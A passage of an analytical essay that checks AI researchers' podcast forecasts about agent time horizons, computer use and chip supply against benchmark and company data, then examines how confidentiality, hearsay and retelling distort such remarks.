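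METR measured three Claude models during the period of Douglas's forecast. It put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) quotes this figure. The last two columns below come from putting each model's two horizons into the curve.

| Model, and when METR added it | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Chance on a two-hour task | Chance on an eight-hour task |
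|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (December 2025) | 4 h 50 min | 27 min | 63% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | about 1 h | 73% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (May 2026) | at least 16 h | about 4 h | 89% | 67% |

If an agent only has to succeed half the time, Douglas was right about a full day's work by February 2026. If it has to succeed 80% of the time, he was wrong about the full day but right about a couple of hours, which Mythos Preview reached just in time. At 90%, agents fell slightly short of even two hours.

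The prediction of a couple of hours only required the published trend to continue, while the full day required progress to speed up. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), published two months before the interview, had found that horizons were doubling about every seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so at that rate the best models would have reached a little over four hours by late May 2026. Progress did speed up. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, which would give almost 11 hours by the deadline.

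Lengthening the horizon from one hour to twelve was also harder than the earlier gains. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, October 2026) reanalysed 228 of the tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks were harder. Lengthening the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than lengthening it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

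The horizons are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But people differ a lot in how fast they work, and an error the size of that difference would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours, and at 5 hours it would fail Douglas's test even at a 50% success rate. However, the human times come only from successful attempts, and accounting for people's failures raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, which favours Douglas's prediction.

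METR says its task lengths reflect how long the work takes someone with little context, such as a new hire, so unfamiliar tasks are a fairly good stand-in for a junior engineer's work. The larger problem is that the tasks are much tidier than a job, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Agents performed substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

### What happened on real work

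OpenAI's own research tasks are closer to a job, and its agents did much worse on them. In a November 2026 update, OpenAI estimated from its records that in March 2026 its agents completed 13% of the tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and that in October they completed 35%. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% to 46%. March falls within the period Douglas's prediction covered, and these estimates suggest that an OpenAI agent could then finish most of a day's work alone about one time in eight.

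But a research lab isn't a fair place to look for junior work. Its staff know their systems well, so a task that takes one of them six hours might take a capable outsider several days. In Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, he mentions an estimate that the gap could be as much as tenfold. In that case, the six-hour task is a 60-hour task on METR's scale, where the curve for Opus 4.6 gives a 29% chance of success. So the difference in expertise could explain much of the gap between the benchmark and OpenAI's 13%, but not all of it. (The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's agents run on different models.)

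Naam thinks the benchmark is badly misleading. He calculates that in real work, AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and broken tools. He estimates that projections based on benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. Differences in expertise might explain only a tenfold gap.

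An agent's success depends at least as much on the kind of task as on its length. In one breakdown, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code. Douglas's prediction would therefore seem right to a manager who used agents only for monitoring.

At the start of the episode, Douglas had made a looser forecast that by the end of 2025 there would be much more conclusive evidence of software agents doing real work. This came true. In January 2026, the independent developer Willison (2026) wrote in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* that significant advances in coding agents over the previous two months had convinced him the industry would change a great deal, though he wasn't sure how.

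### The "nines of reliability"

The difference between a 50% and an 80% horizon was central to a theory Douglas offered Patel in *How LLMs actually think* in March 2024. Patel had suggested that agents hadn't taken off because they couldn't stay on a task for hours. Douglas thought the problem was "nines of reliability", the number of nines in a success rate such as 99% or 99.9%.

If a task has n steps and the agent gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p^n. With ten steps, an agent that is 90% reliable per step succeeds 35% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds 90% of the time.

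| Reliability per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps | Steps before success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

Each extra nine of reliability lets the agent handle a chain of steps about ten times longer, so Douglas thought agents might arrive suddenly. The next increase in model size might lower the loss only slightly but still add the nine that made agents useful.

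He also told Patel that nobody had studied this properly. Most academic tests use single problems, and even SWE-bench, in which models fix real issues from GitHub, mostly had tasks that took under an hour. He wanted someone to group tasks by whether they take minutes, hours or days and measure how well models did at each length. METR published a very similar study a year later.

In May 2025 Patel asked whether the nines of reliability were still the obstacle. Douglas said his earlier description was "in retrospect, probably not what's limiting them", and now blamed missing context, tasks that were too broad, and the lack of a good feedback loop. Bricken disagreed, saying, "I still think that it's the nines of reliability." He said that in early 2024 people had only used agents by copying and pasting through a chat window, and he thought models could do much more than most users assumed if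 someone set them up well. For example, ChatGPT was good at working out where a photo was taken, which he thought depended on a long and careful prompt. Later in the episode he said the nines were also holding back computer use. In an early internal demo, a model had planned a camping trip for him using a US government booking site, but he said cookie banners and other random obstacles on the web were still a problem.

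METR's data can help decide between them. In the simplest version of the theory, every minute of work carries the same risk of a fatal mistake, so a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. Toby Ord worked out this relationship in a 2025 essay on the half-life of AI agents. In METR's data, the 80% horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were only about a tenth of their 50% horizons. Success falls off more gradually with length than the theory predicts, which suggests something other than length makes many tasks hard.

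METR's results for GPT-5 show this more clearly. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR usually makes six attempts at each task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks, not two thirds. For most of these tasks, GPT-5 either could do the task or couldn't, which fits Douglas's revised view, though the third with mixed results fits Bricken's.

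The simple formula also assumes that the agent never recovers from a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time but notices and repairs half its errors, it behaves like one that is 95% reliable, and its success rate on ten steps rises from 35% to 60%. So backtracking, which the o1 team saw emerge from RL, would make an agent more reliable even if its individual steps got no better.

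In March 2025, though, METR still leaned towards something like Bricken's view, writing that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Its latest results tend to support the opposite view. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose tests included much longer tasks and tasks with no automatic check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving exponentially on some tasks but remained weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are roughly what you would expect from Douglas's remark about feedback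 loops.

Nobody has measured how many nines of reliability the models have. METR doesn't report a 99% time horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the result. If one task in fifty had a broken answer check, a perfect model would score 98%.

### Photoshop, flights and taxes

Patel doubted that computer use was only months away from working well. He wondered if it was more like language modelling in 2007, when Google had already trained a large model on two trillion tokens but the methods that made such models useful were still years away. Douglas thought computer use was fundamentally the same as software engineering, except that feedback loops were slightly harder to build. Models could already see the screen, he said. He also thought the labs had hardly tried, because researchers respected a model that could beat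 them at a maths contest but didn't care whether it could beat them at Excel.

Patel asked Douglas whether, by May 2026, he could tell a model to go into Photoshop and apply three effects in a row to a particular photo. "Totally," Douglas said. Patel also asked whether flight booking would be totally solved by then, and Douglas answered, "Yeah, totally."

OSWorld, a test from 2024, gives a rough idea of whether Douglas's prediction came true. It has 369 tasks in ordinary programs, including a web browser, a spreadsheet and the image editor GIMP. People completed about 72% of them. In January 2025, OpenAI reported 38% for the model behind its browsing agent. Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, three months before Douglas's deadline. The labs had also started to care about Excel by then. The TBPN Digest summary lists better work in Excel and PowerPoint among the main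 improvements in Opus 4.6.

An agent that succeeds at 73% of tasks gets three unrelated ones right in a row only 38% of the time, so that score doesn't mean that anything is totally solved. OSWorld also overstates how well models use a screen. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a model could do about 15% of the test's tasks with typed commands alone and could largely rely on short programs for another 30%.

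Companies have also found ways to avoid having an agent operate the screen. In December 2025 Adobe made Photoshop available inside ChatGPT, so a user can type a request for an edit or effect without an agent having to find the right menu. This gives Patel the edited photo, but not through the skill he was asking about. For flights, OpenAI designed its ChatGPT agent to ask the user to confirm before it buys anything, which is sensible but means that someone still has to supervise it.

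Douglas was much more cautious about taxes. He thought a model would be able to click through TurboTax, a popular American tax program, by May 2026, but might well miss something. When Patel asked about going through every receipt to decide which were business expenses, Douglas answered, "If someone at one of the labs cares about it." Patel objected that this wasn't a real prediction, but Bricken thought it was, because the task wasn't hard and someone only had to connect the accounts.

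Patel's objection was right. If a model fails at taxes in December 2026, Douglas can say that nobody cared enough, and his remark that one person-month of effort would solve it has the same problem. Patel also pointed out that the condition implied models still wouldn't be able to do things nobody had trained them for. Bricken thought they could, but that they would need a memory system and access to all of Patel's accounts.

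Douglas attached a similar condition to computer use in general, but handled it better. He said he would be extremely surprised if there were no reasonably robust computer-use agents by May 2026. If there were none, he would expect AGI to take longer, unless labs had put everyone on coding because it was so valuable. He called this exception his "one escape patch" and didn't expect to need it, and judging by the OSWorld scores, he didn't.

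The next forecast to check is about expense reports. Asked whether models would reliably fill in receipts for company expenses by the end of 2026, Douglas said "Absolutely". Whether that comes true depends heavily on what counts as reliable. If a model gets each receipt right 99% of the time, a report with 40 receipts will be free of errors only 67% of the time. At 99.9% per receipt, that rises to 96%.

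### DeepSeek and the supply of chips

Douglas thought DeepSeek had matched the RL compute OpenAI used for o1, but he expected the richer labs to get ahead during 2025 as they scaled up.

This almost certainly happened. According to xAI, its RL compute had caught up with its pre-training compute by July 2025. DeepSeek also scaled up RL, but for V3.2, released that December, its RL compute was only somewhat over 10% of its pre-training compute, and its pre-training runs were far smaller than xAI's. In the V3.2 paper, DeepSeek wrote that the performance gap between closed and open models seemed to be widening. It attributed V3.2's narrower world knowledge partly to less training compute.

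It is less clear whether the gap in ability widened. In late 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, it used its Capabilities Index to put the average lag at about three months. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may not have shrunk that much, but there is no sign that a growing difference in compute had left open models far behind. Douglas's prediction was only about compute, not about whether DeepSeek would stay in the race, which it did at least in 2025.

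Douglas also thought it highly likely that in 2027 and 2028 there wouldn't be nearly enough chips to run all the useful AI workers. Part of the reasoning came from Patel, who put the world's supply at the equivalent of 10 million H100s, growing by a factor of 2.25 to 2.5 a year, and expected growth to run into limits on chip production around 2028. Douglas guessed that AI chips took up only about 5% of the supply chain and wondered whether that could rise to 20% or 30%, which would allow a four- to sixfold increase. He thought any shortage would delay progress only briefly.

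Demand is growing fast enough to make this plausible. OpenAI reports that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026, at the prices it charges customers, up 62% in one month. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day, up 105%. By comparison, Patel's growth rate for chips is equivalent to 7% or 8% a month. But one month at one lab is a small sample, and the staff don't pay these bills themselves. When they were asked what they would give up to keep the best agents for three months, their median answer was 30% of their team's compute.

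### Forecasts by other researchers

Other researchers made forecasts close to Douglas's. In May 2025, Dean said at a Sequoia Capital event that AI could probably work at the level of a junior engineer within about a year. That September, Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind, made predictions in a blog post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, and then discussed them on the MAD Podcast. He extrapolated METR's trend to get the date in his first prediction.

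| Speaker | Claim | Deadline | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean (May 2025) | AI works at the level of a junior engineer | About May 2026 | The same as for Douglas | Partly true |
| Schrittwieser (September 2025) | Models work on their own for a full eight-hour day | Mid-2026 | 50% horizons of 12 hours or more | True at 50% success |
| Schrittwieser (September 2025) | At least one model matches experts in many industries | End of 2026 | – | Not due |
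| Douglas (by February 2026) | Labs solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 | A Gemini co-lead had expected more progress by May | Not due, and vague |
| Alex Wei (2021) | The best AI scores 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems | July 2025 | Models had passed 90% | False, far too low |
| Karpathy (October 2025) | AGI is about a decade away | About 2035 | – | Not due |

Schrittwieser's first forecast is easier to judge than Douglas's because he took both the trend and the success rate from METR. But a model can meet the forecast just by doing well on METR's tidy tasks.

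Wei's forecast proved too cautious. He made it as a PhD student, at the request of his adviser Jacob Steinhardt, and thought at the time that the other forecasters were too optimistic. He recalled it in July 2025, when the OpenAI model he had worked on reached the gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Company leaders, who have more reason to promote their products, did badly over the same period. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) judged that none of three predictions for 2025 had come true: Elon Musk's that chatbots would become smarter than people, Altman's that fully autonomous AIs would join the workforce, and Amodei's that AI would be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. Amodei's figure was too high even for his own company, where Claude wrote a little over 80% of the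 merged code in May 2026.

In his interview with Patel, Karpathy gave the best-known cautious forecast by someone with lab experience. Responding to talk of 2025 as the "year of agents", he said he thought this would be the decade of agents. He said models still lacked several things that an employee has, including the ability to use a computer well and to remember what they had been told. He considered these problems solvable but hard, and after about fifteen years in the field, he felt they would take around ten years to solve.

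He also measured reliability in nines, drawing on his work on self-driving cars at Tesla. By his account, a demo that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and each further nine takes about as much work as the last. He thought the team had got through two or three nines in his about five years there.

Under the simple reliability theory, a tenfold longer time horizon corresponds to one more nine of reliability. METR's 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or roughly 2.3 nines in three years. That is faster than the progress Karpathy saw at Tesla, but part of the rise came between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder. A car also has to be far more reliable than a coding agent before it can run unsupervised.

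A forecast for 2035 can't be settled in 2026, but Karpathy and Douglas disagree about how soon models will be capable of continual learning, which means learning from their work after training, as an employee does. Karpathy listed this among the abilities that models lacked, and expected it to take years. gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) quotes Douglas as saying on the No Priors podcast that it would be solved "in a satisfying way in 2026". If he is right, the obstacle will have lasted little more than one year. However, Douglas didn't specify who would judge whether a solution was satisfying.

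## Why can a candid remark still mislead?

Vague forecasts at least look vague. It's harder to notice the problem when a remark sounds precise and the speaker is being honest.

### What the speaker can't say

Researchers often can't share the detail that would settle a question because it is confidential. When Patel and Douglas discussed on the Dwarkesh Podcast how labs divide RL spending between human guidance and compute, Douglas said, "I can't really talk about where exactly people sit on that scaffold." He would say only that companies were spending more on compute than on human guidance. That could mean 55% of the money or 99%, but with equal budgets, a lab at 55% would spend 45 times as much on human guidance as a lab at 99%.

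In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei withheld a number that his argument depended on. He argued that DeepSeek's V3 model wasn't unusually cheap. He estimated that the cost of a given level of performance fell about fourfold a year, and that V3 was enough worse than the best American models to account for another factor of two. So it would be normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much to train as a year-old American model.

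DeepSeek had put V3's training cost at about $6 million, so V3 would match the eightfold trend if Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost about $48 million. Amodei wrote that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" and that he wouldn't give an exact number. If it cost $30 million, V3 was five times cheaper, which is short of the trend. If it cost $70 million, V3 was almost twelve times cheaper and beat the trend. "A few" suggests the lower figure, so Amodei was probably right, but readers can't check without the exact cost.

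Confidentiality also leads researchers to describe their work through other people's publications. When Patel asked Douglas in 2024 what he meant by "imperfect information", Douglas pointed to the scaling chart in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and to a podcast interview with his boss, Hassabis. Listeners can learn from this answer that Google also tests ideas at increasing scale, but not whether Google's curves were as smooth as OpenAI's.

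### One person's view of a large lab

Douglas's "five times faster" guess was about the whole Gemini programme, but about ten minutes earlier he had told Patel that he had mainly worked on inference and that pre-training hadn't been his full focus. His guess still has some value because he helped design models that would run efficiently, and so worked closely with the people who trained them. But he wasn't in charge of dividing up the experiments, and people who quote the number rarely include his earlier remark.

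Researchers know even less about other labs. In the same interview, Patel suggested that GPT-4 Turbo was a distilled version of GPT-4 that had lost some of its reasoning ability. Douglas asked if there was any evidence for that, because GPT-4 Turbo could simply have been a more efficient design. Bricken compared GPT-4's size with the human brain's, but only "if you believe claims" that GPT-4 had about a trillion parameters. Both were careful, but a listener who remembers only that people from Google and Anthropic discussed GPT-4's size could still think they had confirmed the figure.

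### Who gains from optimism?

Frontier labs need investors and recruits, and both are easier to attract if progress looks fast. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Raymond Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One of them, a startup founder, said labs wouldn't keep their best models secret because they have to raise another $20 billion every year, so they need to manage investors' expectations and show growing revenue. Participants also mentioned a culture of boasting about capabilities. These remarks show that people in the field see the pressure to make progress look fast, but not that anyone exaggerated on a podcast.

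Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs. Incentives might explain the difference, but lab researchers have also seen unreleased models, and people who expect fast progress may be more likely to join a lab. Comparing current and former lab researchers would help to separate these explanations, but the study included only seven current and four former researchers, too few for that comparison.

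People who leave aren't always free to talk either. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Aschenbrenner told Patel that OpenAI had fired him over a safety and security document he had shared with three outside researchers. That is only his account, but it would make a current employee hesitate to give a three-hour interview.

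Sutskever gave Patel long interviews before and after he left OpenAI. In March 2023, as chief scientist, he disputed the idea that next-token prediction could never surpass human performance. In November 2025, as head of his own startup, he said models generalise far worse than people and that the field had to return to research. The change may partly reflect his new employer, but he had also seen two and a half more years of results. People who leave OpenAI also don't all move in the same direction. After leaving, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner forecast very fast progress, while Karpathy forecast a decade of work. Some of them also have new interests to promote. Aschenbrenner, for example, now runs an investment fund that bets on AI.

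The host has commercial interests too. Scale AI sponsored the May 2025 episode in which Douglas compared its revenue with Nvidia's, and Google's Gemini 3 sponsored the one in which Sutskever said Gemini seemed to have got more out of pre-training. There's no sign that the sponsors influenced either remark, and Douglas's did little to promote Scale, since he used the company as an example of how little labs spent on human data.

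### When hearsay comes back as evidence

In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever made two claims about other companies and named his source for both. He attributed the claim that labs now spend more compute on RL than on pre-training to "what people say on Twitter", and he described his source for the claim about Gemini's pre-training in nearly the same words.

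The rumour about Gemini is better supported than the one about RL. It traces back to Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, who had posted about the pre-training gains. The best public evidence for the RL rumour was xAI's chart for Grok 4, which covered only one company. DeepSeek was still using far less compute for RL than for pre-training, so the rumour was wrong for at least one major developer. It may have begun with somebody generalising from xAI.

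Patel also used second-hand numbers in his questions. When Douglas asked what Patel's figure of 100 million H100-equivalent chips by 2028 was based on, Patel replied, "This is just off AI 2027." They used the figure anyway, and Douglas concluded that a severe shortage of chips for running models was highly likely.

Patel's growth rate of 2.25 to 2.5 times a year would turn the 10 million chips of 2025 into 114 to 156 million in three years. This may not be independent support for the 100 million total, because 2.25 is also the growth rate in *AI 2027*'s own compute forecast. A listener could easily count the total, the growth rate and Douglas's agreement as three pieces of evidence, although most of that evidence comes from a single forecast.

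Guests can repeat Patel's own ideas back to him in the same way. In 2024 he described a theory from one of his blog posts that human culture works like synthetic training data, and Douglas agreed and added to it. But Patel had just said that the post was "heavily informed" by talking to Douglas and Bricken, so Douglas's agreement is weak evidence that the theory is right.

In the 2025 interview, Bricken repeated a friend's claim that FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for science, had discovered a new drug, which he called a "new compound". He did warn listeners to check the announcement, which FutureHouse had published two days before the episode came out. The drug was ripasudil, which Japanese doctors already used for glaucoma. The AI system had proposed it for a different eye disease, for which nobody had suggested it before. Finding a new use for an existing drug is interesting,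 but much less so than inventing one.

### How numbers change in retelling

Amodei's $1 million figure for RL spending is probably the most distorted number in these interviews. His essay compared it with $0.1 million and didn't attribute either figure to a particular model.

Patel's paraphrase turned the $1 million into Anthropic's own budget. Douglas did not correct the figure when he explained why labs were waiting to spend more, so his answer sounds like confirmation. The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* left out the comparison and reported that Amodei considered "investments of $1 million" enough for major progress.

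This changes what a reader would expect from more spending. If gains are log-linear, as Amodei later said they were, a lab that raises its spending from $1 million to $2 million gains only about 30% as much as it did going from $100,000 to $1 million. The Decoder's version doesn't show this drop in returns.

The Decoder also wrote that DeepSeek had "reportedly" trained R1's reasoning for roughly $1 million. That figure was Erdil's estimate, not a reported cost, and Epoch AI had labeled it as an estimate. That September, DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 on top of the pre-trained model had cost $294,000 in total, less than a third of Erdil's figure.

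News coverage can also drop hedges. Epoch AI wrote that progress in reasoning models "may slow down" after RL compute caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) quoted that passage correctly, but its headline changed "may" to "will". TechRepublic also reported that OpenAI had claimed a tenfold increase in o3's reasoning training, but that figure was Epoch AI's interpretation of an ambiguous chart.

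Experts make similar changes when they retell each other's remarks. In one episode, Shazeer half-jokingly gave his success rate as 2%. Three months after its release, Douglas told Patel that Shazeer talks about 5% of his ideas working. Douglas may have been thinking of another conversation, but the difference is large, because a researcher needs an average of 50 attempts per success at 2% and only 20 at 5%.

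Sometimes the speaker notices the mistake. In a footnote to his essay, Amodei corrected his statement in interviews that DeepSeek had "50,000 H100's". Press reports had described a mix of H100s and two weaker chips, the H800 and the H20. He wrote that this didn't change much, which is fair for DeepSeek's total computing power, but it matters more for his argument about export controls. By his own account, any H100s must have been smuggled, whereas Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until late 2023 and could still sell H20s there. Someone who heard only the interviews might have thought that all 50,000 chips were smuggled.

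Even a direct quotation may not be exact. In the notes to the Sutskever episode, Patel said that he wants transcripts "reworded to read like essays", not just verbatim, and that he had built a tool to do it. This makes them easier to read, but the tool might remove a word like "maybe". The recording is a safer source for a forecast that relies on one sentence.

### Interviews with a method

Owen (2024) interviewed AI developers in a more controlled way for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, an Epoch AI study with funding from the UK's AI Safety Institute. He used open-ended questions to ask eight people from companies, nonprofits and universities to describe their work, predict how much of it AI would automate in five years, and judge some tests of AI's research ability.

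All eight people Owen interviewed said that engineering and debugging took up a lot of time, while coming up with hypotheses seemed to take relatively little. Five months earlier, Douglas had said that Gemini was held back less by engineering than by compute and research taste. Both accounts can be true despite the apparent contradiction, because Owen asked how people spent their time and Douglas was talking about what limited the programme's speed. Coding can fill a researcher's day even if the lab's progress depends mainly on how many experiments it can run.

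Asking everyone the same questions is useful mainly because it reveals disagreement. One of Owen's example tasks was to replace a model's attention mechanism with a sparser version, then retrain the model and test it. Participant 4, who had spent at least a month on work like this, said an AI that could do it would automate 60% of their time. Participant 8 thought it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". If Patel had interviewed only one of them, his listeners would have taken that person's answer as what AI researchers in general believe.

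Their five-year predictions varied just as much. Two participants expected agents to write code and run experiments from a plain description, two expected only a modest effect, and the other four were in between. One called a 20–50% productivity gain an extremely optimistic upper limit. Two years later, the optimists look closest to the truth, since agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now do some of this work. Owen's method recorded the range of opinion well but couldn't show which predictions were right.

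Field and colleagues gave participants a written definition when a term such as "intelligence explosion" first came up, so that everyone meant roughly the same thing by it. Patel and Douglas, by contrast, never agreed on what "five times faster" meant. Field's participants were also anonymous and could review their quotes before publication, which probably made them franker about their employers but also let them take things back.

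The study's best-known number is that 20 of its 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Field and colleagues found many of them through searches for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement", workshops on related subjects, and contacts from an AI safety programme. They invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. People who worry about the subject are more likely to write about it and to accept an invitation to discuss it, so the result doesn't mean that 80% of AI researchers hold this view.

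Academic papers can also garble the facts. Field and colleagues write that a version of GPT-5 won a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad in August 2025. The result came out in July, and OpenAI had said the model was experimental and not GPT-5.

### Surveys and company accounts

Surveys solve the problem of small samples. Katja Grace and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). But people answering a survey can't be asked what they mean, and the wording of a question can change their answers a lot. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that they could take over every occupation. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. An interviewer who got both answers from one person would ask about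 the 69-year gap.

Most respondents also didn't work at a frontier lab, so they couldn't have known how Anthropic divides its RL budget. A company's accounts are a better source for that kind of fact. Anthropic's share filing is more reliable than an offhand remark about spending because the company can face legal penalties for false statements, and outside auditors check its annual figures, usually more thoroughly than its half-year ones. Auditors can confirm what Anthropic paid for chips, but not that ten times more chips would make research five times faster. Accounts also don't explain why a lab chose one experiment over another.

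### The case for a long conversation

Patel could react to answers nobody had planned for. Douglas's warning that changes which help a small model can hurt a large one came out only because Patel asked what he meant by "imperfect information". A questionnaire would have drawn out that warning only if someone had already known about the problem.

A second guest can also correct the first, as Bricken did when he said Douglas's claim about bottlenecks applied only to Gemini. Owen's participants could not respond to each other, so participant 4 never had to explain the 60% figure to participant 8.

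Podcast guests also speak under their own names, so an interviewer can ask them later about what they said, as Patel did with Douglas's theory about the nines of reliability. In 2024, the anonymous participant 7 made one of the boldest forecasts in Owen's study, predicting that one huge model would manage the codebase, run the experiments and perhaps oversee the next training run. Outsiders can't ask participant 7 about it or find out whether they worked at a lab.

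The two methods can also work together. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, another study based on interviews with AI researchers, cites a Sequoia Capital source when it reports that OpenAI employees "have claimed" that o1 wrote some of the proposed changes to the company's code. Forethought used this claim as background for its own interviews, in which five researchers considered what would limit progress if AI did all the research.
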